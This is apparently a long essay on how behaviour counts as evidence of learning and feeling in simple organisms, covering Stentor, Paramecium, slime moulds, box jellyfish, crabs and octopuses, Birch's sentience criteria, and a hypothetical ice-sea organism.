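By 1900 the argument had moved to single cells. The physiologist Jacques Loeb explained much of their behaviour by tropisms, a term he took from botany. A plant may turn its leaves until light falls on them evenly. Loeb thought an animal lit from one side likewise turns because the light acts unequally on its two sides. Braitenberg's vehicles turn for much the same reason. On this view, a creature that swims towards a lamp isn't looking for light any more than a plant is when it turns its leaves.

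Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, describe how the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings came to disagree that unlearned tropisms could explain how single cells behave. His best evidence was *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped pond cell just visible to the naked eye. It anchors itself to debris and sweeps food into its mouth with beating hairs called cilia. When Jennings repeatedly squirted a red powder at one, it rested at first and then bent away. If the powder kept coming, it changed the beat of its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. An unlearned tropism should produce the same response to the same stimulus. Since the powder was the same each time, Jennings inferred that something inside the cell had changed, and he took pains to show that it wasn't tiredness.

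Jennings thought that if the amoeba were a large animal that people met every day, its behaviour would at once lead them to attribute pleasure, pain, hunger and desire to it, on precisely the same basis as they do to a dog. *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* (Money, 2026) quotes his sentence in full. Jennings was predicting how people would react, which doesn't imply that amoebas feel anything. In the preface to *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), he wrote that nobody could verify claims that animals are conscious or claims that they are not.

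Jennings's comparison of amoebas with dogs could make us take amoebas more seriously or be less confident that dogs feel pain. The comparison is somewhat weaker now, because the case for pain in dogs no longer rests so heavily on behaviour. But Jennings seems right that an amoeba as large as a dog would be much harder to ignore, even though its size would not be new evidence about its feelings.

### The wrong Stentor

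In 1967 two psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, reported that they couldn't reproduce Jennings's results, and specialists largely stopped believing his findings. But they had been unable to obtain *Stentor roeseli*, so they had used *Stentor coeruleus*, which strongly prefers to swim about and swam away whenever they released the powder. *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena, 2019) suggests that behaviourists of the time put so much weight on the environment that one species may have seemed as good as another.

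Dexter and his colleagues got the right species from a pond on an English golf course. Jennings's red powder rarely worked, perhaps because its composition had changed over a century. They tried other particles and settled on tiny plastic beads in water containing a little sodium azide, which is toxic. They squirted pulses of the mixture at about seventy cells through a fine glass needle and filmed what happened.

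The cells' behaviour varied a great deal, and few went through the whole sequence Jennings had described. To see whether there was any order, the team compared the counts with those expected if each behaviour were equally likely to be present or absent, or to come first or second.

| What the team checked | Cells that fitted | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted before letting go | 44 of 44 | 22 |
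| Bent or changed its cilia before letting go | 30 of 44 | 22 |
| Bent or changed its cilia before first contracting, among cells that did both | 40 of 44 | 22 |

The first and last results are more than five standard deviations from chance, and the middle one is about two and a half. The order Jennings described was real, but less strict than he had suggested.

After each contraction, a cell seemed to have an even chance of letting go. About half of the cells remained attached after one contraction, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. If the chance was the same each time, a cell did not need to keep a record of how often it had contracted.

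The experiment has a weakness that matters for Jennings's inference. The team adjusted the pulses to each cell as they watched it, and they acknowledge that the azide may have built up from one pulse to the next. If it did, a stronger response to a later pulse might reflect a stronger dose, and there would be less reason to infer that the cell had changed how it responds.

### A horse that read his questioners

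Dexter and his colleagues also considered whether they had been prompting the cells without realising it, as people once prompted a horse called Clever Hans. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him and sincerely believed that Hans could calculate. A commission that examined Hans in 1904 found no trickery.

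The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers, and in other trials he blocked Hans's view of the questioner. Hans usually failed in both conditions. Questioners had been leaning forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightening up when the count was right, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them straighten. Pfungst made these movements himself even when he tried not to. The earlier observers had been careful, but they had watched the horse instead of the people. They wrongly thought Hans could do arithmetic and missed how well he could read human posture.

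Dexter and his colleagues think prompting is implausible in their case, because they would have had to learn, without noticing, how to produce the sequence they were looking for. They also once hit two cells with the same pulse and got different responses. These arguments against prompting seem convincing, but they don't remove the worry about azide.

In 1894, a decade before the commission met, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published a rule to prevent errors of this kind. Under Morgan's canon, we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen him discover the trick by accident while pushing his head through the railings, and then slowly get better at it. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

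Critics have asked why the lower explanation should be the default. If two closely related animals behave alike, explaining their behaviour by different mechanisms may be more complicated than explaining it by the same one. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the refusal to see humanlike traits in other animals "anthropodenial". In 2008 the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick recommended dropping Morgan's canon and following whichever explanation the evidence supports, even if that sometimes means remaining undecided. After first stating the rule, Morgan himself added that it does not exclude a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

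Fitzpatrick's advice seems better. Pfungst refuted the arithmetic explanation by finding conditions in which it and the humbler explanation predicted different behaviour, not by pointing out that a humbler one was available. The canon is even less useful for deciding what something feels, because it ranks faculties such as reasoning and habit, and it isn't obvious that pain is a higher faculty than either. Nobody knows which faculties would count as higher in the ice-sea organism.

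### Can one cell learn?

People who expect a simple explanation may also examine the evidence for it less carefully. Gershman and his colleagues think this happened with the work of Beatrice Gelber, who tried in the 1950s to train *Paramecium*, another single-celled pond organism. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a dish of them, and every third time she coated it with bacteria, which they eat. After this training, more of them clung to a clean wire than before. This didn't happen in untrained groups or in groups exposed only to clean wires. In later experiments the effect lasted up to twelve hours.

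Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that the wire might have left bacteria in the water around it, so the cells could have been responding to food without remembering anything. Gelber answered that she had stirred the water between trials, and Jensen replied that she hadn't stirred it enough. When a second team stirred vigorously just after training, the effect vanished, which they took as support for Jensen. James McConnell, who studied learning in flatworms, suggested that the stirring itself might have disrupted the trained behaviour, just as a well-trained rat might not run its maze right after being shaken.

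Gershman and his colleagues, who find Gelber's evidence convincing, interpret the result differently. They suggest that vigorous stirring spread the food through the dish, so the wire no longer predicted where it was. Animals also stop responding to a signal when it loses its predictive value. The stirring experiment fits either interpretation, but the sceptical one prevailed for decades. Gershman told The Scientist that the criticism persisted because it matched what people already assumed about single cells.

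Jensen's objection also applies to the ice-sea organism. When it avoids a place where a probe warmed it, it may carry some record of the encounter, or it may be responding to a change in the water, caused either by the probe or by a chemical the organism released when it was warmed. Observers could check whether individuals that had never met a probe also avoided the place. If they did, a change in the water might explain the avoidance.

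More recent experiments have strengthened the case for learning in single cells, though not conclusively. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes *Paramecium* learning to react to a tone that had accompanied an electric shock, and still reacting at least a day later. Other experiments with shock or heat found no such effect. Gershman's group at Harvard has since posted a preprint, *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*, about the species that had given Jennings disappointing results in 1967. According to a Russian news report, Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*, the researchers gave a dish of several dozen cells a weak tap, followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over ten pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap and then less likely. Weak taps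 alone didn't produce this rise and fall.

The researchers think the cells learned to associate the weak tap with the strong one. A strong tap might also make a cell more sensitive to any tap for a while, and a comparison with cells given only weak taps can't rule that out. A better comparison is to give cells the same number of weak and strong taps, but at unrelated times. Gershman and his colleagues report that *Paramecium*'s learned response disappeared in a 1979 experiment of this type, which suggests that the response depended on the pairing.

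### A slime mould in a maze

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends most of its life as a plasmodium, a single very large cell with many nuclei. According to *The role of noise in self-organized decision making*, contractions about every two minutes drive its fluid contents back and forth through a network of tubes, which it can rebuild within hours.

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and his colleagues let a slime mould plasmodium fill a small maze and put food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and left a thick tube along the shortest route. In 2010 they arranged oats on a plate like the towns around Tokyo. *Model organism as boundary object* recounts that the mould joined the oats in a pattern fairly close to the real railway network. A person given either task would probably compare routes on a map, but nobody has found anything in the mould that resembles a map.

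A simple model can produce the same result without one. *An Improved Physarum polycephalum Algorithm for the Shortest Path Problem* sets out its equations. The flow Q through a tube is

Q = D(p₁ − p₂) / L

where L is the tube's length, p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at its ends, and D measures how easily fluid passes through it, which increases with its thickness. More flow thickens a tube, and a thicker tube carries more flow.

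Suppose two equally thick tubes join the same two pieces of food, one twice as long as the other. The pressures at their ends are the same, so the short tube carries twice as much fluid. If each tube's conductivity, D, then adjusts in proportion to its flow, the short tube's D becomes twice the long one's, and it carries four times as much fluid. The ratio of their flows doubles every round. After ten rounds it is over a thousand to one, and the long tube has practically disappeared without any part of the mould comparing the two lengths.

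The model's developers fitted its adjustable parameters to networks they had already seen. *Stepwise slime mould growth as a template for urban design* also points out that the model starts from a ready-made mesh of tubes, so it skips the stage in which the mould searches for food. *Physarum* also does things that the tube rule was not designed to explain. It can learn to ignore an unpleasant chemical, and *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports that one cell can pass on a learned response to another by fusing with it. Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, treat the mould's fading response to a repeated stimulus as a separate problem. Solving the maze doesn't show that the mould plans its routes, but the mould can do more than the tube rule describes.

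### Jellyfish without a central brain

The Caribbean box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* is about the size of a fingernail. It hunts tiny crustaceans in the shafts of light between mangrove roots, and because its skin is only one cell thick, bumping into a root can injure it. It has 24 eyes in four clusters. Each cluster has its own nerve centre, and no single centre combines the information from all four.

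Until recently, most biologists doubted that jellyfish and their relatives, including *Hydra* and sea anemones, could learn by association. The 2021 review *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* found only one positive report for the group, in a sea anemone, and later attempts to repeat the result had failed.

Two years later Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and their colleagues tested how well box jellyfish avoid obstacles, which the animals have to do every day. They put the jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall. The faint grey stripes looked like distant roots, so at first the jellyfish swam too close and hit the wall. Within seven and a half minutes they were hitting it about half as often and keeping about 50% further away.

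The researchers then removed single eye clusters from jellyfish and showed them moving grey bars. The clusters produced no signal to swim away until the team had paired the bars with weak electrical pulses to mimic a collision, so a cluster can apparently learn without the rest of the animal.

This result makes it harder to dismiss a creature for having no central brain, but it also weakens the inference from learning to feeling. If a detached eye cluster can learn to avoid a collision, either the cluster has feelings or this kind of learning doesn't require feelings. The second seems more likely, though nobody has shown it. Researchers who study pain in crabs, bees and octopuses therefore look for more than learned avoidance.

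### Does a simple mechanism count against feeling?

Learning how the slime mould finds its route can remove a reason to think it feels something, but it doesn't show that the mould feels nothing. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain cell can feel a disturbance, and that it would be 90% likely to recoil if it could and 30% likely if it couldn't. When she sees it recoil, her estimate should rise to 25%. She then discovers a mechanism that makes the cell recoil in either case, and that she would be equally likely to find whether or not the cell had feelings. The recoil is no longer evidence of feeling, so her estimate should return to 10%.

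Her estimate should fall below 10% only if the mechanism itself is evidence against feeling, as it might be if she found only a few simple parts in the cell. If she found a mechanism that closely resembled the ones behind pain in animals, her estimate should rise.

Habituation, in which a response to a repeated harmless stimulus fades and then recovers after a rest, is a good test case because it is widespread. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, describe it in fruit flies, cultured cells, *Stentor* and a small electrical circuit made with a resistor, a capacitor and diodes. They prove that a linear system whose output never falls below zero can't habituate, because its response to two stimuli is the sum of its responses to each, so the first can't weaken the response to the second. But a fading trace of past stimuli,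 combined with a simple nonlinear rule, is enough. Since hardly anyone thinks the circuit feels anything, habituation alone is very weak evidence of feeling.

UCSF (2026), whose scientists did the research, announced that the single-celled *Stentor coeruleus* learns to ignore repeated jolts by using molecular machinery like that of human neurons. This is weak evidence that *Stentor* has some of what makes us feel, because we have billions of neurons with such machinery and there is little reason to think that each of them has feelings. The resemblance is also incomplete. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that stop the cell from making new proteins sped up this learning, the opposite of their effect in animals.

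A mechanism should therefore lower the estimate more if it explains more of the behaviour and if we know that the organism uses it. Observers of the ice-sea organism don't know its mechanism and have only models such as Braitenberg's vehicle, so they should give its withdrawal less weight as evidence of pain without concluding that it feels none.

### Which way did the errors run?

Clever Hans is the clearest case of people overestimating an animal's intelligence, and anyone who saw planning in the slime mould's route would have made a similar mistake. In both cases, the mistake was to assume that the organism was thinking because its behaviour resembled something humans do by thinking. Researchers exposed the error by removing a cue or by finding another process that would produce the same result.

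Researchers also underestimated organisms, and these errors were harder to notice. Psychologists dismissed *Stentor roeseli* because a different species had failed the test, and earlier researchers had tried without success to train the jellyfish's relatives. Gelber's *Paramecium* is probably another example, though her results are still open to dispute. Even the cut polyp was briefly underestimated. We can't tell from these few well-known cases which kind of error is more common, partly because an ability that everyone wrongly dismissed may never have been tested again.

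A negative result is particularly hard to interpret when nobody knows what an organism can sense or what matters to it. Even with Jennings's own description to work from, Dexter and his colleagues admit they could easily have concluded that his procedure didn't work. There is no such description for the ice-sea organism. If it failed to associate a flash of light with a warm probe, that might show only that an animal from a dark sea has no use for light.

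## Which behaviour counts as evidence of feeling in an unfamiliar body?

A fair test of the ice-sea organism would use things that already matter to it, such as heat, food and the places it visits. Researchers who study animal pain design their tests this way and look for markers of sentience, which are traits that experiments can detect and that sentience would credibly explain. No marker proves that an animal feels anything, but some are much harder than others to explain if it doesn't.

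### Why pulling away is weak evidence

When you touch a hot stove, your hand starts to move away before you feel any pain. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, point out that the pain can't cause the movement. If another animal pulls away just as quickly, its movement is therefore poor evidence of pain.

In experiments, severed octopus arms pulled back from pinches, acid and fresh water but not from a gentle touch or seawater, so they could distinguish harmful from harmless contact without a brain. Biologists call the detection of harmful stimuli nociception, and the receptors that do it nociceptors. Most animals have nociceptors, and most people doubt that a severed arm can suffer.

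Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, explains what pain might add to a reflex, which gets the animal away from harm but has little lasting effect. The nerve circuits behind pain take resources to grow and run, so pain probably evolved because it changed what animals did afterwards. An animal in pain might protect its wound, avoid the place where it was hurt, or give up something valuable to make the pain stop. An unfelt process could bring the same benefits, so this argument can't show that an animal is in pain, but it does suggest which behaviour to look for.

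### What a hermit crab gives up

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and almost never leave one unless another is available. For *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave some crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Some of the crabs were living in a species of shell they prefer, and others in one they like less. Each shocked crab received ten shocks of 8 volts, 20 seconds apart.

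Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer of them left shells of the preferred kind. Some of those that left attacked the shell as they would in a fight over it. Most crabs stayed in their shells, and the researchers then offered them a new one. Compared with unshocked crabs, the shocked ones approached the new shell sooner, inspected it for less time and were more likely to move in.

In a related experiment, the researchers raised the voltage until the crab left its shell. Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, reports that the kind of shell made no difference to the voltage at which crabs first flinched, but crabs left preferred shells at 17.7 volts on average and other shells at 15.0. He interprets the flinch as a reflex and the departure as a decision. In a later experiment, 95% of crabs left their shells when the water had no added smell and 80% when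 it smelled of a harmless animal, but only 41% when it smelled of a predator.

In a motivational trade-off like this, the animal weighs escaping harm against something else it needs. This is much better evidence of feeling than the flinch, since a simple reflex wouldn't depend on how good the shell was or what was outside. Elwood says that trade-offs are consistent with pain but don't prove it. That seems right, because an extended Braitenberg vehicle could make the same trade-off without feeling anything.

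In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues tested whether bumblebees make a similar trade-off between heat and sugar. They offered the bees feeders of different colours, some heated to 55 °C, hot enough to harm a bee. When the unheated feeders held strong sugar solution, the bees avoided the hot ones. As the researchers weakened the sugar in the unheated feeders, the bees fed more from the hot ones. The bees chose by colours they had learned, so the decision must have involved memory as well as the heat they felt at the time.

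The ice-sea organism also crosses a warm zone only for rich food. But the bees' choices changed gradually with the sugar, while the organism's crossing might be all or nothing. Even sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, can suppress a reflex when a second stimulus is present. Observers could vary both the food and the temperature to see whether the organism will cross mild warmth for ordinary food but greater heat only for better food.

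### Wounds, memory and pain relief

An animal that tends a wound must register where on its body the wound is. In 2008 a team including Elwood tested this on 144 glass prawns. They brushed one antenna of each prawn with either seawater or benzocaine, a local anaesthetic, then applied acid, caustic soda or plain water to the same antenna, or pinched it. After the acid or the caustic soda, the prawns rubbed that antenna against the tank and pulled it through their small claws. Prawns given benzocaine did less of both.

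The rubbing is more informative than the effect of the benzocaine, because an anaesthetic that blocks the signal from the antenna will reduce any response to that signal, whether or not the response involves pain. Benzocaine also reduced the prawns' tail-flicks, which the team regarded as reflexes.

Puri and Faulkes found no such rubbing in three other species. Elwood replies that they tested far fewer animals (17 to 24 in each analysis) and used a different acid and unsuitable statistics. He is defending his own result, but the reply is reasonable, and there is other evidence that crustaceans tend injuries. When another scientist injected formalin into one claw of shore crabs of one species, the crabs rubbed the claw and held it against their shells, and 20% of them shed it, while none of the untreated crabs shed a claw.

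Learned avoidance is harder to interpret. As with the tapped *Stentor*, a shock may simply make an animal more reactive in general. This is called sensitisation, and it also occurs in jellyfish and sea anemones. Giving the animal a choice can help rule it out. Shore crabs hide from bright light, so researchers gave them two dark shelters and delivered repeated 10-volt shocks in one of them. On their second trial, most crabs returned to the same shelter, even if they had been shocked there. On the next trial, those that had been shocked were more likely to switch. Sensitisation alone would not explain why they chose the other shelter. When the crabs could reach only one shelter at a time, though, they didn't seem to distinguish between the two.

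Even real learning may not require feeling, as the box jellyfish's detached eye clusters suggested, and people can learn simple associations unconsciously. Birch and his colleagues wrote in 2021, before the eye-cluster experiment, that no jellyfish or sea anemone convincingly met any of their criteria. In humans, awareness is more strongly linked to more demanding kinds of learning, such as trace conditioning, in which a gap in time separates the signal from the event it predicts, and reversal learning, in which the learner must adjust when the rule switches.

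Seeking pain relief is probably the most convincing sign of feeling an animal can show without speaking. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of some pygmy octopuses and kept them in a chamber they had previously preferred. Afterwards they avoided that chamber. When she numbed the injured arm with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, the octopuses came to prefer the chamber where they had felt its effects. Uninjured octopuses given lidocaine developed no such preference. The injured ones also picked at the injection site with their beaks.

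Birch and colleagues report that Crook also recorded continuing activity in the nerves between the arms and the brain after the acid, and that it stopped when she gave lidocaine. The preference is stronger evidence than these recordings. If lidocaine were simply pleasant, the uninjured octopuses should have liked it too. The injury seems to have left the injured octopuses in a lasting state they valued escaping, which is close to what we mean by pain.

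### The eight criteria

In their review at the London School of Economics, Birch and his colleagues judged each group of animals against eight criteria, which they revised from a 1991 list meant for vertebrates. The first four concern the nervous system and the other four concern behaviour. The right-hand column shows how confident someone using their method could be that the ice-sea organism meets each criterion.

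| Criterion | Confidence for the ice-sea organism |
|---|---|
| 1. It has nociceptors | Very low |
| 2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very low |
| 3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions | Very low |
| 4. Its own nerve chemicals, or drugs such as painkillers, change its responses to harm as they would if they eased pain | Very low |
| 5. It makes flexible trade-offs between harm and reward | Medium |
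| 6. It protects injured parts of its body in flexible ways | Very low |
| 7. It learns to associate harm with neutral signals, or learns new ways to avoid harm | Medium |
| 8. When injured, it values a painkiller or anaesthetic | Very low |

Low confidence means that there is little evidence either way, not that the animal probably fails. High confidence means that the evidence has convinced the reviewers, though some reasonable doubt remains. They then count the criteria that an animal meets with high or very high confidence.

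| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong |
| 5–6 | Strong |
| 3–4 | Substantial |
| 2 | Some |
| 0–1 | Sentience unknown or unlikely |

Octopuses met seven criteria, true crabs met five, and the group that includes hermit crabs met three. Those three did not include criterion 5, trade-offs, which the reviewers had only medium confidence that these crabs met, despite the experiments with shells. They gave true crabs a low rating for the same criterion because of a lack of experiments. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, Barr and Elwood (2024) later found that shore crabs balance the two.

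These ratings suggest that medium confidence is generous for the organism's trade-off, since its observers have less evidence than the reviewers had for hermit crabs. The organism also rates no higher than medium for learning, because its avoidance of warmed places could reflect a change in the water. It therefore meets no criterion with high confidence and falls into the lowest grade. Birch and his colleagues say that sentience should be considered unknown when it is unclear whether the remaining markers are present, as it is here, and unlikely only when good research has shown that they are absent.

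### How high could it score?

If the organism passed every behavioural test anyone could devise, but nobody learned anything about its nervous system, observers still couldn't be confident that it met any of the first four criteria. Even the drug test in the fourth requires compounds that affect the nervous system, and nobody would know whether the organism had one. Observers could therefore be confident of at most four criteria, which would count as substantial evidence.

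In practice, an unfamiliar animal could probably meet at most three of the criteria through behaviour alone, because it can't show that it values a painkiller until researchers have one that relieves its pain. Three criteria still count as substantial evidence, so the grade stays the same. For the evidence to count as "strong", someone would have to find out what is inside the animal.

This limit would be strange for aliens who flew a spacecraft here and described their injuries in detail, because the evidence that they feel would be rated no higher than "substantial" until somebody examined their nerves. Birch and his colleagues accept that reports are the best evidence of feeling in other humans, but they leave reports off the list because it is for animals that can't give them. They describe the scale as a rule of thumb and ask people to consider all the evidence, which would include what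 the aliens said.

For the organism, the limit seems more reasonable. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) report in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that rats can still protect themselves flexibly after surgeons disconnect the upper part of their brains, and that cats in the same condition can learn simple associations. Most researchers assume that these animals aren't conscious. If that's right, an animal could show two of the three behaviours the organism is capable of without feeling anything.

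The criteria about nerves have a similar weakness. An unconscious human has nociceptors, brain regions that integrate information and pathways between the two, and still responds to painkillers, so they meet four criteria without any present experience. The weakness is limited, because the criteria are meant to identify animals capable of feeling, and an unconscious person may still have that capacity. But it shows why neither half of the list is enough alone.

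Counting how many criteria an animal meets can also make the evidence look more varied than it is. An animal can't meet the third criterion without meeting the first two, and the fourth and eighth both depend on how it responds to drugs. Two octopus experiments that use the same anaesthetic might therefore add two to the total but share the same mistake.

### Is five out of eight a reasonable standard?

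Birch and his colleagues recommend that the law treat animals as sentient if they meet at least five criteria. Fischer and his colleagues defend that threshold with a historical example. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, including birds not used in farming or research. Fischer and his colleagues found that birds would have met only three criteria on the evidence available in 1969. Scientists had identified some of the relevant brain regions, tested painkillers on birds and shown that birds could learn to avoid unpleasant things, but nobody had yet tested birds for trade-offs, flexible protection of wounds or a preference for painkillers.

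If that evidence justified protecting birds, it is hard to object that five criteria are too few. Insects as a class now meet seven, according to Fischer and his colleagues. The group containing cockroaches and termites meets six, as does the group containing flies and mosquitoes.

One could object that people already had good reason to think birds were sentient, so the 1970 decision didn't depend on the experiments. Fischer and his colleagues reply that the view that birds were mere automata was much more respectable then. Behaviourism was still influential, and many scientists thought consciousness required a neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, which birds lack. This is a good answer about what people believed in 1970. But we may approve of the decision partly because later research supported it, and we might judge it differently if birds had turned out to feel nothing.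 The example shows that a low standard can lead to a good decision, but not how often it would.

They also suggest changes that might reduce the number of animals wrongly treated as sentient. One is to count good evidence that a trait is missing against an animal. The present scheme treats a failed test like a test that nobody has run. Another is to give the criteria different weights. For example, seeking pain relief might be worth two points and learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the points. The organism's avoidance of warmed places would then earn 0.25. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but people could see whether their disagreements about them changed the result.

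The remaining change is to make better use of evolutionary trees. Nobody has looked for nociceptors in fleas or scorpionflies, but their closest relatives, the flies, have them, and the genes behind them are ancient and widespread. It is reasonable to think that fleas have them too. Other traits are gained and lost so easily that we can infer little about one species from its relatives. Using evolutionary trees would make judgements about insects more accurate, but it can't help with the organism until its relatives are known.

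### Looking mainly for pain

The 2021 review defines sentience broadly enough to include joy, comfort and boredom, but nearly all its criteria concern harm. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, a later paper from the same group, states that the framework focuses on pain. This focus made sense for advising on animal welfare law, which is mostly about preventing suffering. But it could lead researchers to overlook an animal that rarely feels pain but suffers from isolation, or one that feels mostly pleasure.

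*Dimensional welfare beyond pain* argues that welfare protections should reach beyond pain for this reason. It recommends first using the criteria to establish that an animal's welfare is at stake. A second framework, which Birch and two colleagues published in 2020, would then be used to describe what else matters to the animal. That framework has five dimensions: how finely an animal perceives the world, how finely it evaluates things as good or bad, how unified its experience is, how far its experience connects over time, and how far it is aware of itself.

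This addition is useful for captive octopuses, because a tank with nothing painful in it might still be a bad place for them to live. It doesn't fully solve the problem for an unfamiliar animal, which would first have to meet enough of the pain-centred criteria. The ice-sea organism, for example, exchanges pulses with others. If being cut off from them distressed it, tests with heat might never reveal this. It would be better to test whether it gives up food to stay in contact.

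### The transfer problem

Researchers learned which behaviours go with pain mainly from humans, who can say when something hurts, and from mammals with similar brains, such as laboratory rats, which meet all eight criteria. When researchers apply the same markers to an animal with a very different body, they have to assume that the markers still indicate pain. This transfer problem gets worse the less an animal has in common with us.

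Some of the assumptions are practical. Gibbons and her colleagues could choose 55 °C because they knew what temperatures harm a bee. Nobody has shown that warmth damages the ice-sea organism, which may avoid warm water only because there is less food there. A prawn can pull a sore antenna through its claws, but an animal with no limbs might not be able to tend a wound, however much the wound hurt.

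Drug tests rely on even stronger assumptions about an animal's chemistry, and results from crabs have already proved hard to interpret. In early experiments, morphine reduced crabs' responses to electric shocks, and naloxone, which blocks morphine in humans, reversed the effect, so morphine seemed to be relieving pain. But morphine also made the crabs respond less to an alarming sight.

Elwood and his colleague Stuart Barr designed an experiment in which pain relief should make crabs more active. They put shore crabs in bright light near a dark shelter, where some of them received shocks. If morphine dulled the pain, crabs given the drug should have gone back inside more readily. Instead, they hardly walked for about ten trials, whether or not the shelter gave shocks. When the drug wore off, they avoided shocks as other crabs did. In a later experiment, morphine did not change how crabs rubbed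 or shed a leg injected with acid. Elwood concludes that the early studies had probably mistaken reduced movement for pain relief.

He doesn't think this shows that crabs feel no pain, since they might regulate it with other chemicals. He also admits that if morphine had worked, people would have claimed the result as support for pain. A test that could have supported pain should count at least slightly against it when it fails, and how much depends on how likely the drug was to work. Morphine had some chance of working in a crab, but a drug from Earth might have any effect on the organism. If one stopped it from backing away, observers would need to check that it could still swim to food through cool water.

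Behaviour can be evidence of a capacity even in an unfamiliar body. An octopus's eye is built very differently from ours, but Birch and colleagues point out that nobody concludes from this that octopuses can't see. Eyes may have evolved as many as forty times, according to Fischer and colleagues. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks feeling requires a brain like ours. But we can test whether an octopus sees without examining its eye because we know what seeing allows an animal to do. We know much less about what feeling allows an animal to do, which the markers would need to show.

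### Three responses

Theories of consciousness face a version of the transfer problem that Henry Shevlin calls the specificity problem. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once. If the theory requires broadcasting exactly like ours, it excludes all other animals, but if it requires only that parts share information, it might include an office computer network. Testing the theory only on humans can't show which details are essential, because all humans share them.

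Birch tries to avoid choosing a theory of consciousness. His "theory-light" approach rests on one modest assumption, that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes some tasks possible or easier for an animal. These tasks probably include trace conditioning and reversal learning. He recommends looking for a cluster of these abilities, then checking whether the whole cluster disappears when researchers make the stimulus so weak or brief that a human would no longer notice it.

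Researchers could try this without opening the organism, by giving it fainter and fainter warmth and seeing how its responses change. Suppose it still backed away from the faintest warmth, but stopped remembering the place, weighing the warmth against food and adjusting when the warm places moved, all below the same level. That would suggest that these abilities depend on a single process which the reflex doesn't need.

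The result would still need interpreting. We know the process involves experience in humans because people tell us what they noticed. In the organism, the abilities might disappear together because they all rely on a memory store that faint signals don't reach. Shevlin defends a modified version of Birch's approach that gives theories a modest role, and this case shows why that might help. Without some idea of what consciousness does, we can't say why one shared process is evidence of feeling and another is not.

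Tim Bayne and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers extend tests for consciousness gradually. They would start with healthy adults, who can confirm whether a test gives the right answer, then try it on people who are harder to judge, such as infants and unresponsive patients, and compare the results with other tests. If several tests agreed, researchers could trust them more, much as people came to trust thermometers, and move on to other animals, revising the tests as they went.

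This is the most careful of the three proposals, and it would have helped with Kate Bainbridge, whose brain was similar to those on which researchers could check their tests. It is much less useful for the organism. There are many steps between a healthy adult and an octopus, and the animals at each step share nerves and ancestors with those before them. To get from the octopus to the organism, researchers would have to do without shared nerves and shared ancestors at once. Birch's approach seems the best place to start because it needs the least information about the organism's insides, but for the same reason its results would leave more room for doubt.

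### How markers affect people's moral judgements

A marker's scientific value is separate from whether people care about it. In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues asked 652 English-speaking adults about imaginary aliens. In each of three experiments, participants read about pairs of species that differed in only one or two ways. They then learned that a fire had trapped a group of each species and scientists could save only one group. They also rated how conscious each species was. The researchers deliberately didn't define "conscious".

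One group always contained ten aliens that had the feature in question. If a participant saved those ten, the next participant faced the same choice with one more alien in the other group, and if not, with one fewer. After about a hundred participants, the size of the other group hovered around the number that people valued as much as the ten. The second experiment, with 212 people, gave these averages:

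| What the ten aliens had or did | Number of the other aliens valued equally |
|---|---|
| Could tell very similar shades of red apart | 16.2 |
| Could link a light to a treat a second later | 14.6 |
| Noticed dirt on their own face in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Had DNA made of the same building blocks as ours | 12.2 |
| Had eyes side by side, not one above the other | 11.1 |
| Had red blood, not yellow | 10.9 |
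| Had two limbs, not five | 10.1 |
| Hid when caught stealing | 9.7 |

Features that made people think the aliens were more conscious generally made them value the aliens more. The exceptions were the two that suggest self-awareness, the mirror and the hiding, which raised ratings of consciousness more than the value people placed on the aliens' lives. The third experiment, whose plan the researchers had registered in advance, gave much the same pattern with 390 people.

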